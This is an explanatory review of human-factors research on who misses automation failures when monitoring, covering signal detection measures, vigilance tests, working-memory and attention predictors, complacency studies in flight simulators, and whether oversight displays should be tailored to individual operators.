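# Who misses anomalies when monitoring automated systems, and whether oversight interfaces should adapt to each person

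## What monitoring demands and how differences between people are measured

Monitoring means watching an automated system to notice when it errs and step in. Pilots do this when the autopilot is flying, as do power station operators. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, were writing about the problems with this arrangement by the early 1980s. In *Adaptive Automation*, a report for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins (2020) conclude that automation still challenges the people who run it.

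In the control room of a nuclear plant, an alarm system checks far more readings than an operator could follow and displays a message when one leaves its normal range. The display is nearly always right. But if a sensor fails, it might show a normal flow of water through a pipe that is almost dry. The operator has other work to do, and the false reading looks much like a true one. Only some operators would catch it. Could a test or signs of fatigue show beforehand who will miss it, and should the display depend on who is watching?

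A yes to the first question does not settle the second. Suppose that display B helps everyone to catch more errors than display A does. Then everyone should have B, however much people differ in skill. Fitting the display to the person makes sense only where people differ in how much a given display helps them, which is a person-by-interface interaction. The strongest case is a crossover, where some people do best with A and others with B. (A weaker interaction can still matter if B is expensive and the plant can afford only a few.)

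### Automation, its failures and its levels

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing on its own what a human formerly did. O'Hara and Higgins explain that the nuclear regulator's definition omits "formerly" because engineers now design functions they never expected a human to perform.

An automation failure is an error by the automated system. It can be a miss, where the system overlooks something real, or a false alarm, where it reports something that is not there. A miss contributed to a collision on the Washington Metrorail in 2009, which O'Hara and Higgins recount from the official investigation. A faulty track circuit stopped detecting a train standing on it, the control system kept sending speed commands to the train behind, and nine people died.

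The 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214 at San Francisco is a borderline case under the definition. The pilots believed that the autothrottle was controlling the airspeed, but it was in "hold" mode, which does not control airspeed, and the pilots were not controlling it either. Strictly speaking, the automation made no error, because it behaved as that mode prescribes. The crew still had to notice the problem, which, like monitoring in general, required knowing what the system was supposed to be doing at that moment as well as seeing what it did.

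How hard monitoring is depends partly on how much the system does. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sort the functions a system can take over into four classes: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each class to a greater or lesser extent, called the level of automation. O'Hara and Higgins use a scale of five levels for nuclear plants.

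Level 1 is manual operation, where the operators do everything.

Level 2 is shared operation, where the system does some of the tasks.

Level 3 is operation by consent, where the system acts only when the operators direct it to, and they watch it closely.

Level 4 is operation by exception, where the system runs essentially by itself, though the operators must approve critical decisions and may intervene.

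Level 5 is autonomous operation, where the operators watch and act as a backup if they can.

The effect of a lapse of attention depends on the level of automation. Under operation by consent, an operator who overlooks an error approves it. At higher levels, the error usually takes effect unless somebody interrupts, so an operator only has to be looking elsewhere to let it through.

In adaptable automation, the operator changes the level of automation, as a pilot does with an autopilot, whereas in adaptive automation the system changes its own level or display. Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013) make this distinction in *What to Automate*, as does Johnson (2025), who lists events, workload indices and performance among the possible triggers for adaptive systems. O'Hara and Higgins use "adaptive" for both and count the operator's command as another trigger, so the term's meaning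 varies between sources. They also note that changing the level by hand gives the operator an extra task, possibly at the worst moment, while a change the system makes unasked can disorient the operator.

Adaptive automation usually responds to current conditions rather than to a person's lasting abilities. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, 60 students each operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle from a desk, and for about half of them the automation was a sound that marked each change on a map. In the adaptive condition, the automation turned on and off with the difficulty of the task, following the same rule for everyone. A designer could instead use a test score to set a fixed level of automation for each person. That would fit the interface to the person without being adaptive or adaptable in the usual sense.

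### Hits, false alarms and two numbers that separate them

The number of automation failures a person catches is a poor measure of monitoring performance by itself, because anyone can catch every failure by objecting to everything the system does.

Signal detection theory deals with the problem. The signal here is an automation failure, which the monitor either reports (a hit) or does not (a miss). When the automation is working properly, the monitor either leaves it alone or reports an error that is not there (a false alarm). This means a false alarm by the person, not by the machine. The hit rate H is the share of failures that the monitor reports, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of failure-free cases that the monitor wrongly reports.

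The theory assumes that every case gives the monitor some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies from case to case in a bell curve. Failures have a bell curve of their own, with the same spread but a higher average. The monitor reports an error whenever the evidence passes a certain point, the response criterion. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the distance of the reporting point from the midpoint between them. Both come out of the two rates:

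d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. A d' of 0 means the monitor cannot tell failures from sound cases. A monitor with a positive c needs a good deal of evidence before reporting a failure, while one with a negative c reports on a slight suspicion.

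Now take two monitors, Ana and Ben, who each catch 70% of the errors.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 5% | 0.52 | −1.64 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Ben | 70% | 30% | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 | 0 |

Ana and Ben have the same hit rate, but Ana is about twice as sensitive and uses a much stricter criterion for reporting an error. If she used Ben's neutral criterion, she would catch about 86% of the errors, with a false alarm rate of 14%. If Ben had to match her current false alarm rate of 5%, he would catch only about 28%.

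The contrast is worse when errors are rare. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases, of which 10 are errors. Ana and Ben each find seven of the errors, but Ana also raises about 50 false alarms and Ben about 300. Roughly one in eight of Ana's reports is right, compared with one in 44 of Ben's, so a supervisor would soon stop listening to Ben.

A strict criterion and low sensitivity also call for different remedies. A person who misses errors because of a strict criterion may only need to be told that a missed error does more harm than an unnecessary check. A person with low sensitivity needs something that makes errors easier to see, or training, or a different job. The formulas for both measures assume the two equal bell curves. They also fail when someone catches every error or none, because z is then infinite and the analyst has to adjust the rates first.

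### Testing working memory and attention

To predict who will miss errors, researchers need to measure something about people before the watch begins. Two abilities come up again and again.

One difference between people is working memory capacity, or how much a person can hold in mind and use while doing something else. Mashburn, Tsukahara and Engle (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention Control*, define it as the ability to use attention to keep items in memory despite distraction or interference. A common test is the operation span task. The person judges whether a simple equation, such as (1 × 2) + 1 = 3, is true, then sees a letter to remember, such as F. This repeats, usually for two to eight rounds, and then the person has to pick out the letters in the order they appeared.

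The equations make it hard for people to rehearse the list under their breath, as they can in a simple span test such as repeating a string of digits. Reading research gave an early reason to prefer the harder kind of test. In 1980 the psychologists Daneman and Carpenter had people read sentences and then recall the last word of each, and the scores predicted reading comprehension well. Those scores might have reflected reading skill, but in 1989 Turner and Engle replaced the sentences with arithmetic. Mashburn and colleagues recount that the new scores predicted comprehension just as well, while simple span scores did not correlate with it.

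The other ability is attention control, which means keeping attention on a goal and resisting distraction. Burgoyne, Tsukahara and colleagues (2023), in *Nature and measurement of attention control*, describe the antisaccade task as a "gold-standard" measure of it. (A saccade is a quick jump of the eyes.) The person watches a screen without knowing when or on which side the next event will come. An asterisk flickers on one side, then a letter appears briefly on the opposite side, and the person has to identify the letter. People look toward a flicker almost by reflex, and anyone who does so will probably miss the letter. The task is designed to require almost no memory. The score is the share of letters identified correctly.

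People who do well on tests of attention tend to do well on tests of working memory, and Mashburn and colleagues argue that attention is the main reason why working memory tests predict so much else. Both works come out of Randall Engle's laboratory at Georgia Tech, which has built several of the tests and has a theory to defend. Researchers who use drone, cockpit and driving simulators disagree about which ability matters for monitoring.

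### Traits, states and how far to trust a score

A test score reflects both traits, which are lasting differences between people, and states, which change within one person. Fatigue is a state. So is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detecting rare signals over a watch, although how steeply a person declines may also be a trait. Traits could guide hiring or the design of a display that stays the same for years, but states are useful only if someone can measure them during the shift.

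States also affect tests of traits. Burgoyne and colleagues describe a test that adjusted its time limit and was meant to hold each person's accuracy at 75%, but actual accuracy ranged from about 69% to 95%. They suggest one possible reason is that the method assumes a person's ability is constant throughout the test, while effort and fatigue vary.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between people rather than noise. One estimate of it, internal consistency, shows whether the parts of a test rank people similarly on the same day. Another, test–retest reliability, shows whether two sessions rank them similarly. For the antisaccade task, Burgoyne and colleagues report an internal consistency of .92 and a test–retest reliability of .73. Temporary states probably explain some of the gap, since a bad night's sleep can lower a person's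 whole score in one session but not the next. The test–retest figure is more relevant for predicting how someone will do at work next month.

Some well-known tests, such as the Stroop task, are less reliable. In this task people name the ink colour of a printed word, and they are slower when the word and colour clash, as when "BLUE" is printed in red. The usual score is the difference between a person's times on matching and clashing words. Subtraction removes what the two times have in common, which includes most of what is stable about the person, and keeps the measurement error of both. If each time has a reliability of .90 and the two correlate at .80, the reliability of the difference is (.90 − .80)/(1 − .80), or .50. Burgoyne and colleagues write that only a quarter of the variation in such a score is real, but by the standard definition it is half, because reliability is already a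 share of variance and needs no squaring.

A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores go together. It has to be squared to give the share of the variation in one set that the other explains, so a correlation of .30 between a test and monitoring performance would explain 9%. Assuming bell curves again, about 60% of the people in the upper half on the test would also be in the upper half as monitors, compared with 50% by chance. At a correlation of .50, the figure would be two in three. Correlations of this size may be useful to a company choosing among hundreds of applicants, but they are weak grounds for telling a particular operator that she will miss the next error.

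Noise in either measure shrinks the observed correlation between them. On average, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are .50, the observed correlation is half the true one and explains a quarter as much variance.

In monitoring research, the monitoring score itself is often the unreliable measure. Errors have to be rare if the task is to resemble the job, so there are few chances to score each person. In a hypothetical group whose true hit rates average 70% and typically differ from that by 10 percentage points, the observed hit rate would have a reliability of only about .33 if each person faced 10 errors. With a single error each, the reliability would be about .05, and even a perfect test of the underlying ability could explain no more than about 5% of the variation in who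 caught it. If the true correlation between attention control and detection were .50, a study using the antisaccade task (reliability .73) and 10 errors per person would be expected to find a correlation of about .25. Attention control would then appear to explain 6% of the variation in detection, when it really explains 25%. A weak correlation in a small experiment is therefore poor evidence that the ability does not matter.

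Statisticians can correct for the noise in individual tests by giving people several tests of each ability and estimating the "latent" ability that the tests share. When Burgoyne and colleagues did this with three new 90-second tests of attention control, it accounted for 75% of the variance in the ability to multitask. Employers will predict less of that variance because they have to hire on the scores themselves, which include the noise.

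Choosing the right display for each person is even harder, because the benefit of a display is a difference score, the number of errors a person catches with display B minus the number they catch with display A. Suppose the score on each display has a reliability of .80 and the two scores correlate at .60, which is low enough that some people could gain noticeably more than others. The reliability of the gain is then only .50. On the assumptions above, even getting each score to .80 would require showing every person about 80 errors on each display.

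## Vigilance tests: do the same people miss signals in every task?

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed echoes on their screens during long watches. He simplified the job into a task that became known as the clock test, in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial. The pointer took one step every second but occasionally jumped twice the usual distance, and the watcher had to press a key at each double jump. The test lasted two hours, with only 12 double jumps in each half hour among nearly 1,800 ordinary steps.

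The hit rate dropped by about ten percentage points after the first half hour and then kept falling more slowly, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* describes the clock test as a tool for recruiting radar personnel, and says that even highly motivated people found it hard to stay attentive for so long. Research still includes both the idea that some people are better watchers and the idea that people in general get worse over time, and the two suggest different remedies.

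### Why detection falls during a watch

The best-known explanation for the decline is resource theory, which holds that watching for signals is hard mental work and uses up a limited supply of attention faster than it recovers. Matthews, Warm and Smith (2017), in *Task Engagement and Attentional Resources*, summarise evidence that the decline is steepest in demanding tasks. For instance, sensitivity drops within five to ten minutes when experimenters blur the digits that people are looking for. Fast-paced tasks are especially prone to decline if they are "successive", meaning that the watcher has to compare each item with a standard held in memory. In a "simultaneous" task, everything the watcher has to compare is on the screen.

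Nobody can measure the supply directly, so Matthews and colleagues use a questionnaire score called task engagement as a marker for it. The score combines energy, motivation and concentration, and it correlates with the speed of blood flow in arteries that feed the brain. But someone who was merely bored would also report low energy and poor concentration.

The main rival explanation, the underload view, is that the task demands too little, so people get bored and their minds wander. Resource theory suggests making the task easier, whereas the underload view suggests giving people more to do. A compromise, the resource-control account, holds that people's mental resources stay constant but their control over them weakens, so more of those resources go to daydreaming.

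A stricter response criterion could produce the same fall in hits without any loss of alertness. People often expect more signals than they get, and as they learn this they may want more evidence before pressing the key. Suppose a watcher's hit rate drops from 85% to 73%. If her false-alarm rate also drops, from 5% to 2%, her sensitivity (d') stays at about 2.7 and she has only become stricter. If her false-alarm rate stays at 5%, her sensitivity has fallen to about 2.3.

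Another possibility is that watchers stay as alert as ever most of the time but have brief lapses of attention, which become more frequent as the watch goes on. Adam, Mance and colleagues (2015), in *The Contribution of Attentional Lapses to Individual Differences in Visual Working Memory*, tested whether attention switches off in this way, though they used a memory task rather than a watch. In each of 300 trials, people saw six coloured squares for a quarter of a second and then had to give the colour of every one. If they were always either fully attentive or absent, their scores should have clustered around two values, their normal capacity and the score expected from guessing. The scores fitted better with attention that varies by degrees, so a lapse may just be the lowest level of attention.

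### One ability or several?

Early studies gave reason to doubt that vigilance is a single ability that an employer could measure with any convenient test. People's rankings stayed fairly stable across sessions of the same task, but not across different kinds of task.

In 1976, Raja Parasuraman studied how consistently people perform across vigilance tasks. According to Matthews and colleagues, his work led to the view that consistency depends on what the tasks have in common, including whether the signals are seen or heard and what kind of judgement they require. In 1977, he and Roy Davies compared simultaneous tasks, which show the items to be compared together, with successive tasks, which require people to remember a standard. Scores on two tasks of the same type correlated more highly than scores on one of each, which suggests that holding a standard in memory makes demands that a direct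 comparison does not. In their 1982 review of the field, Davies and Parasuraman called the practical implications of research on individual differences "disappointing".

Later results gave more support to a general ability. In *Cognitive Predictors of Vigilance* (1993), Matthews, Davies and Holley reported three studies using short, fast and deliberately hard tasks. People who were quick and accurate at a demanding visual search also tended to have higher overall sensitivity in the vigilance tasks. Performance on simultaneous and successive tasks was now generally correlated too. Perhaps easy tasks are not demanding enough to reveal a shared ability.

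Matthews and colleagues tested the question more directly in data from 220 people at the University of Dundee. Each person did a simultaneous task and a successive task, both lasting 12 minutes. A pair of horizontal lines flashed up every second, and a quarter of the pairs were targets. In the simultaneous task, one line of a target pair was 20% longer than normal, and in the successive task both were. A statistical model with two correlated abilities fitted the hit rates better than a model with one ability. Participants made so few false alarms (under 5%) that the researchers could not calculate sensitivity, so some of the agreement between tasks may come from people who are cautious about responding in both.

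The evidence favours the view that vigilance depends on both a shared ability and skills particular to each kind of task. How much is shared remains uncertain, because the higher correlation between matched tasks could partly reflect ordinary perceptual skill. Someone who judges length well, for example, will do well whenever the signal is a longer line, regardless of how well they sustain attention. A test for control room operators should therefore resemble the job in its signals and its demands on memory. A good score on the clock test is weak evidence that an operator will notice a flow reading that contradicts a pump's status.

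### Working memory and the slowest responses

Working memory capacity is an obvious candidate for the shared part. *Working Memory Capacity and Sustained Attention* (Unsworth and Robison, 2020) reported four experiments that compared students' working memory capacity with their performance on the psychomotor vigilance task. In this task, a row of zeros on a screen starts counting up after a wait of one to ten seconds, and the person presses the spacebar as fast as possible. The standard version takes ten minutes, or about 75 trials. Each student also took three working memory tests of the operation span type, which the researchers combined into one score.

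In the first experiment, with 161 students, responses slowed by an average of 98 milliseconds between the first two minutes and the last two. Students with higher working memory capacity responded faster overall, with a correlation of .33. Capacity was only weakly related to speed in the fastest fifth of each student's responses, with a correlation of .17, compared with .28 in the slowest fifth. It also correlated at .37 with having fewer lapses, defined as responses slower than half a second.

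The next two experiments changed the wait. In the first, 110 students did the task both with the usual varied waits and with a fixed wait of two seconds. With the fixed wait, their responses no longer slowed over time and had no reliable relation with working memory capacity. The correlation between working memory capacity and the number of lapses was .19 with varied waits and .07 with the fixed wait. In the second experiment, another 143 students did one version with a fixed wait of two seconds and another with eight. Working memory capacity was related to their slowest responses only with the eight-second wait. The students also answered occasional questions about what they had just been thinking. They reported mind wandering 34% of the time with the long wait and 16% with the short one, and those with low working memory scores reported more of it than the others only with the long wait.

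Unsworth and Robison explain this by the intensity of attention, meaning how strongly a person is engaged at a given moment, not what they are attending to. Pressing a key when a number moves is easy, but staying ready to do it at an unknown moment takes effort, because people have to keep raising their own alertness without an outside cue. They claim that people with low working memory capacity can reach the same intensity as others but do so less consistently, so a few of their responses come very late. When the signal always arrives after two seconds, people can use the regular timing to get ready and rely much less on raising their own alertness.

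Unsworth and Robison considered several alternative explanations. If people with low capacity never became fully ready, they should have been slower on every trial, including their best ones. If they were slow to get ready, this should have hurt them most when the wait was always two seconds, but the difference vanished there. Yet when the wait varied, the gap was largest after the shortest waits, which does look like slowness in getting ready. Unsworth and Robison suggest that low scorers may delay preparing because they expect a wait of about five seconds. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the effect explained only about 1–2% of the variance.

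Their largest experiment, with 319 students and varied waits, gives the account less support than the others. Working memory capacity correlated about equally with speed in every fifth of responses, from .25 in the fastest to .22 in the slowest, roughly as expected if people with high capacity were simply quicker. Unsworth and Robison answer by pooling their data with five earlier studies, for a total of 1,551 people. In the pooled data, the correlation was .13 in the fastest fifth, .23 in the fourth and .20 in the slowest. Speed on the slowest responses still correlated with working memory capacity after they controlled for each person's fastest responses. Lapses therefore seem to matter beyond general speed, though a correlation of .20 explains only 4% of the variance.

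The comparison of two-second and eight-second waits also has a flaw. Both versions had 80 trials, so participants waited a total of nearly 11 minutes in the long version and less than three in the short one. Some of the extra mind wandering may come from the longer session rather than the longer individual waits.

A larger problem for anyone interested in missed errors is that nobody can really miss the signal in this task. The numbers keep counting until the person responds. A half-second delay is a sign of inattention, but an automation failure that looks almost normal could escape a fully attentive person. The experiments therefore bear on one reason for missing errors and not on the ability to recognise them. (Later studies in simulators also pit working memory against attention control as a predictor.)

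### Overall level and steepness of decline

Two watchers can miss the same number of signals in different ways. One may detect 90% of signals at first and only 60% by the end, while the other detects 75% throughout. An employer might rate them equally for two-hour watches, but the first would be the better choice with a break every 20 minutes. So it matters whether a test predicts a person's overall detection rate or how steeply it declines.

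Working memory capacity predicts the decline less dependably. In Unsworth and Robison's first experiment, it correlated at .37 with a smaller slowdown over the session. The correlation was .17 for the varied waits in the second experiment, which was not statistically significant, and .18 in the largest experiment. The last correlation shrank to .05 once the researchers controlled for each person's slowest responses. When they left out every response over half a second, students still slowed by about 35 milliseconds over the session, but those with low capacity slowed no more than the rest. It seems that students slow mildly for reasons that have little to do with working memory, and that some also have lapses far more often than others.

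The evidence on task engagement is mixed. Matthews and colleagues report that in one study, engagement correlated with both the level of performance and its decline over time, but more strongly with the level. In two other studies, the performance of highly engaged people declined less, even after the researchers controlled for their starting level. Matthews and colleagues used only the average detection rate in their own models.

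Measurement error could explain much of this inconsistency. Overall level is fairly stable from session to session on the same task, but the decline is a difference score, and difference scores tend to be less reliable. The clock test, for example, has 48 signals over two hours. If people's true hit rates averaged 75% and typically differed from that by 10 percentage points, the overall hit rate would have a reliability of about .73. If their true declines from the first half hour to the last varied just as widely, the observed decline would have a reliability of only about .25, because each of the two rates is based on 12 signals. Unsworth and Robison report the reliability of their working memory tests but not of the decline. Their correlation of .37 does show that the decline scores were more than noise, at least in that experiment.

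One testing session therefore does not yet provide a good basis for setting a personal limit on each operator's time at the screen. A long series of watches might, if the operator's skill did not change over the series.

### A test battery for military watchkeepers

Since no single test predicts much, researchers have tried combining several. In *Predicting battlefield vigilance*, Matthews, Warm and colleagues (2014) note that standard psychometric tests typically predict less than 10% of the variance in vigilance. They gave 462 people a battery of cognitive ability tests, a short, intense vigilance task and questionnaires about stress, then had them monitor a simulated battlefield display for 60 minutes. The display task had four versions, representing different operational requirements.

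The battery predicted between 24% and 44% of the variance in monitoring performance, depending on the version, which corresponds to correlations of about .49 and .66. If scores follow a bell curve, between two thirds and nearly three quarters of the people in the upper half on the battery would also be in the upper half as monitors. For a test with a correlation of .30, the figure would be about 60%, so the battery would be considerably better for choosing recruits.

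The battery's usefulness in recruiting is harder to judge, because a regression chooses the weights that best fit the people studied and usually predicts less accurately for new people. Part of the battery is a vigilance task, so the study partly shows that people who do well on a short vigilance task also do well on a long one. This is useful to an employer and supports the idea of a shared ability, but it does not explain why some people are better. The relation between ability and vigilance also changed with the demands on working memory, as expected from the earlier work on matched tasks.

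The stress questionnaires raise a different difficulty because they measure a temporary state. In a second study, Matthews and colleagues tested 204 people on two separate days, and 96 of them had a common cold on the second day. Those with colds detected fewer signals and felt less engaged. In the statistical model, the loss of engagement accounted for the whole effect on vigilance, but not for the effect on simple reaction time. The colds were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. But if engagement works this way, a test battery that includes it will predict performance on a watch the same afternoon better than on one a month later. A supervisor could still use the questionnaire at the start of a shift.

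### Is the task at fault?

The argument against selecting people for vigilance is that almost everyone gets worse at monitoring over time, so the job must be at fault. Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, argued in 2013 that this decline comes from the way experimenters design vigilance tasks, giving people a dull display with no control over it and then recording their boredom. If he is right, a vigilance test measures tolerance for a badly designed task, and it would make more sense to fix the design than to hire for that tolerance.

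Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, similarly recommend that employers shorten watches, rotate staff and give more of the monitoring to machines, whoever is on duty, but their reasoning is different. They think the limit on vigilance may be biological, and that no display or training will remove it. They cite a review of occupational studies in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding work. Among lifeguards, experience and working memory capacity affected the decline but did not eliminate it. Even experienced meditators get worse over time. Caffeine and the stimulant modafinil substantially reduce the decline but do not prevent it entirely.

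Unsworth and Robison's results lend some support to changing the task for everyone. Setting the wait at two seconds cut the average number of lapses from 7.9 with varied waits to 4.9 in one experiment, and from 6.0 with an eight-second wait to 2.9 in the other. This change doesn't require testing anyone's working memory first. People with low capacity gained somewhat more in their slowest responses, which is a kind of person-by-interface interaction, but high scorers were also faster with the short wait, so one version was best for both groups. However, in the first of these experiments, students pressed the key too early about ten times on average with the short wait, compared with two to three times with varied waits.

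A designer cannot make automation failures occur every two seconds, but could add routine checks at a steady pace. The experiments do not show whether such checks would help operators notice a rare failure between them.

Sharpe and colleagues overstate how much time on task explains. They report that the effect size in the occupational studies, partial eta squared, often exceeded .70, and conclude that time on task alone accounts for most of the variance in performance. But when researchers measure the same people repeatedly, this statistic normally leaves out the stable differences between them. If ten operators had hit rates ranging from 50% to 95%, and each dropped by exactly five points during a watch, partial eta squared for time would be 1, its maximum, although nearly all the variation in hits would be between operators. The effects were also far smaller in the laboratory work described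 above, at .16 to .27 in the task versions where people slowed or missed more signals over time.

People differ widely even where the average decline is clear. In Unsworth and Robison's largest experiment, students had 4.2 lapses on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7, and 64 of the 319 had none. Some of that spread is luck, because the test lasted only ten minutes. Even if everyone worked shorter watches, some people would probably still miss far more signals than others.

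Sharpe and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that a hard biological limit is unproven, and that experienced operators in some settings can compensate with procedures and knowledge of the plant. They regard differences in capacity as real and moderately stable, and want employers to consider them when assigning roles, but doubt that screening could eliminate failures. The redesign they favour includes rotation, but also some adaptation to the individual, through systems that track an operator's attention by pupil size or brain activity and change the level of automation accordingly. They know of no safety-critical field that has set standards allowing such systems into routine use.

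## Flight and search simulators: who notices when automation fails?

Most vigilance tests give people one thing to watch, but a pilot watches the automation while also flying the aircraft and managing its fuel. Incident reports suggest that complacency is most likely when a crew has many tasks at once. A simulator can recreate that workload and lets researchers choose when the automation fails.

An early experiment in which people had only one task found little sign of complacency. Prinzel (2002) describes it in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, a NASA report. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours, with an automated aid that failed once early and once late. People responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, whereas growing complacency would have made them slower.

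### Three tasks at once

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did two tasks manually, tracking (keeping a moving marker on its target) and managing fuel, while an automated routine found and corrected malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine failed only by missing malfunctions, which the person then had to catch.

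For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 56.25% or 87.5% according to Prinzel. For the others, the share alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant group was detecting substantially fewer failures than the alternating group.

Whether reliability stayed constant seemed to matter much more than how high it was. Prinzel reports that people did equally badly with constant low reliability and constant high reliability. The two percentages correspond to 9 and 14 out of 16, so if there were 16 malfunctions in each ten minutes, the poor automation left seven to the person and the good automation left two. People still did not watch the poor automation well, even though they had plenty of evidence that it was unreliable.

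Prinzel explains this with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form an impression of a thing when they first meet it and never reconsider if it keeps behaving the same way. Automation that changes every ten minutes would keep giving them reason to reconsider.

When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. A vigilance decrement, by contrast, often appears when people have nothing else to do. People in the simulator therefore seem to have missed failures mostly because of how they divided their attention. Nobody else would do the tracking task if they neglected it, while the automation would probably work without them. Eye-tracking supports this explanation, since Metzger and Parasuraman found in 2005 that operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the part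 of the screen that showed the automated process.

It is less clear whether this is complacency. Complacency means checking a system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, but the 1993 experiments measured how many failures people caught, not how often they checked. Someone who checks a reliable system only occasionally because other work is pressing may be dividing their time sensibly and will still miss some errors. A researcher has to work out how often that person should have checked before calling them complacent.

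The experiments show that changing the task can greatly affect monitoring, whoever is doing it. In 1997 the same three researchers moved the automated task to the centre of the screen, but people with constant automation still monitored it poorly. Varying the reliability improves detection, but nobody would want to make a real system worse to achieve that. Assuming 16 malfunctions per ten minutes, automation that alternated between high and low reliability left people more than twice as many to catch as automation with constant high reliability, so a higher detection rate would not guarantee fewer missed malfunctions. Giving some of the person's other work to somebody else looks more promising, if somebody else can do it.

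### Asking people about their attitudes

Even under the same load, some people may neglect automation more readily than others. In 1993, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire to measure this tendency. *Lessons Lost Nothing Can Go Wrong Automation Induced Complacency* (2021), a review from the research organisation MITRE, describes it as 20 statements that people rate on a five-point scale, though other accounts list 16. One statement is that cash machines save people time compared with a bank teller. The first 139 respondents were undergraduates, and another 175 undergraduates gave similar results.

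The questionnaire's statements are mainly about trust in everyday machines. A person could trust cash machines completely and still watch an autopilot closely, so the questionnaire is useful only if its scores correlate with how often people actually miss failures.

Singh and colleagues (1993), in *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation*, tested this with 24 non-pilots, using the same three tasks and the same contrast between constant and variable reliability. Among people who scored high on the questionnaire, those with more complacent attitudes tended to catch fewer failures. The correlation between complacency potential and detection rate was −.42, which would explain about 18% of the variation in detection within this group.

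The result is weak evidence for using the questionnaire to select operators. If half of the 24 people counted as high scorers, the correlation is based on 12 people, and the true value could plausibly lie between −.80 and .20. Because the correlation covers only high scorers, it also cannot show whether they miss more than low scorers do, which an employer would want to know. Singh and colleagues call the relationship "modest".

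They also tested extraversion, which was unrelated to monitoring, and energetic arousal, a questionnaire measure of how alert and active people feel. Arousal was somewhat more predictive. When reliability was constant, people with high scores detected more failures at first than people with low scores. Arousal is a state, so this fits the evidence from vigilance tests that engagement on the day matters. But the advantage was only initial, and the later part of a watch is the most dangerous.

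Other researchers have claimed broader links with personality. DeVries (2001), in *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures*, compared monitoring with complacency potential, proneness to boredom and everyday lapses of memory and attention, and concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. *The Impact of Personality Traits on Automation Complacency in Human-Machine Collaborative Systems* links complacency to low conscientiousness, high openness and low agreeableness in 48 people who did similar tasks. With five traits, several measures of complacency and so few people, one or two links could easily appear by chance. Another research team would need to find the same three links before a designer relied on them.

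Prinzel studied self-efficacy, a person's confidence in being able to do a particular task. He concluded that it reduces the potential for complacency but also limits how people manage their workload and makes other lapses of awareness more likely. An airline that selected pilots for confidence in their own monitoring might get pilots who monitor better but are worse at handing over work when overloaded.

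By 2019 the original questionnaire was out of date (some items were about video recorders and library card catalogues), and psychologists published a replacement. They wrote ten new statements about using and watching automation when busy, and 475 people recruited online rated them. The statements fell into two largely unrelated groups. Five were about handing work to automation, and five were about whether it needs watching, for instance whether constant monitoring is a waste of time.

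The respondents also said how often they would check the automation in five imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car. People who thought that automation needs little watching said they would check less often, with a correlation of −.38. The developers' main figure of −.42 is a regression slope, and it matches the figure from 1993 only by coincidence. Imagined checking correlated at only −.07 with the items about handing over work and at −.08 with the original questionnaire. Correcting for the reliability of both measures would raise the original questionnaire's correlation only to about −.10, so measurement error does not explain why it is so weak.

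The new monitoring items are more relevant, but they predicted what people said about themselves a few minutes later in the same survey. Someone who has just agreed that watching automation is a waste of time is unlikely to claim to watch it constantly. Nobody in that study monitored anything, so the correlation of −.38 doesn't show whether the items predict misses. The developers recommend testing the scale against eye movements and delays in noticing real failures. The questionnaire evidence on observed misses still comes mainly from small experiments with the older scale.

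### Misses and false alarms on several displays

The 1993 experiments had one automated task, and its only failures were misses. Many operators supervise several automated systems that differ in reliability and can also raise false alarms. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Everyone did the task under both low and high workload.

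Automation misses went undetected about 2.5 times as often as automation false alarms, probably because a false alarm gives the person something on the screen to check, while a miss leaves them to find an object the system hasn't pointed out. The 1987 crash of a Northwest Airlines jet at Detroit, which killed 154 people and left one survivor, involved this kind of miss. According to Prinzel's account of the official investigation, the crew had not extended the wing flaps and slats, and the take-off warning system failed to alert them.

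People also detected fewer failures under high workload, which agrees with the 1993 finding that other tasks interfere with monitoring. A display's reliability, however, made little difference to how well people caught its errors. Eye-tracking showed that they spread their attention about equally over the three displays. Foroughi and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, in which people by default trust or distrust the system as a whole rather than judging each display separately.

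Dividing time evenly across the displays is probably inefficient. The 70% reliable display makes six times as many errors as the 95% reliable one, so if the errors are equally serious and equally hard to see, the operator should spend more time on it. One remedy would be to show everyone how reliable each display has been. This would require no information about the operator, but the experiment did not test whether people would use the reliability figures.

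### One miss in forty minutes

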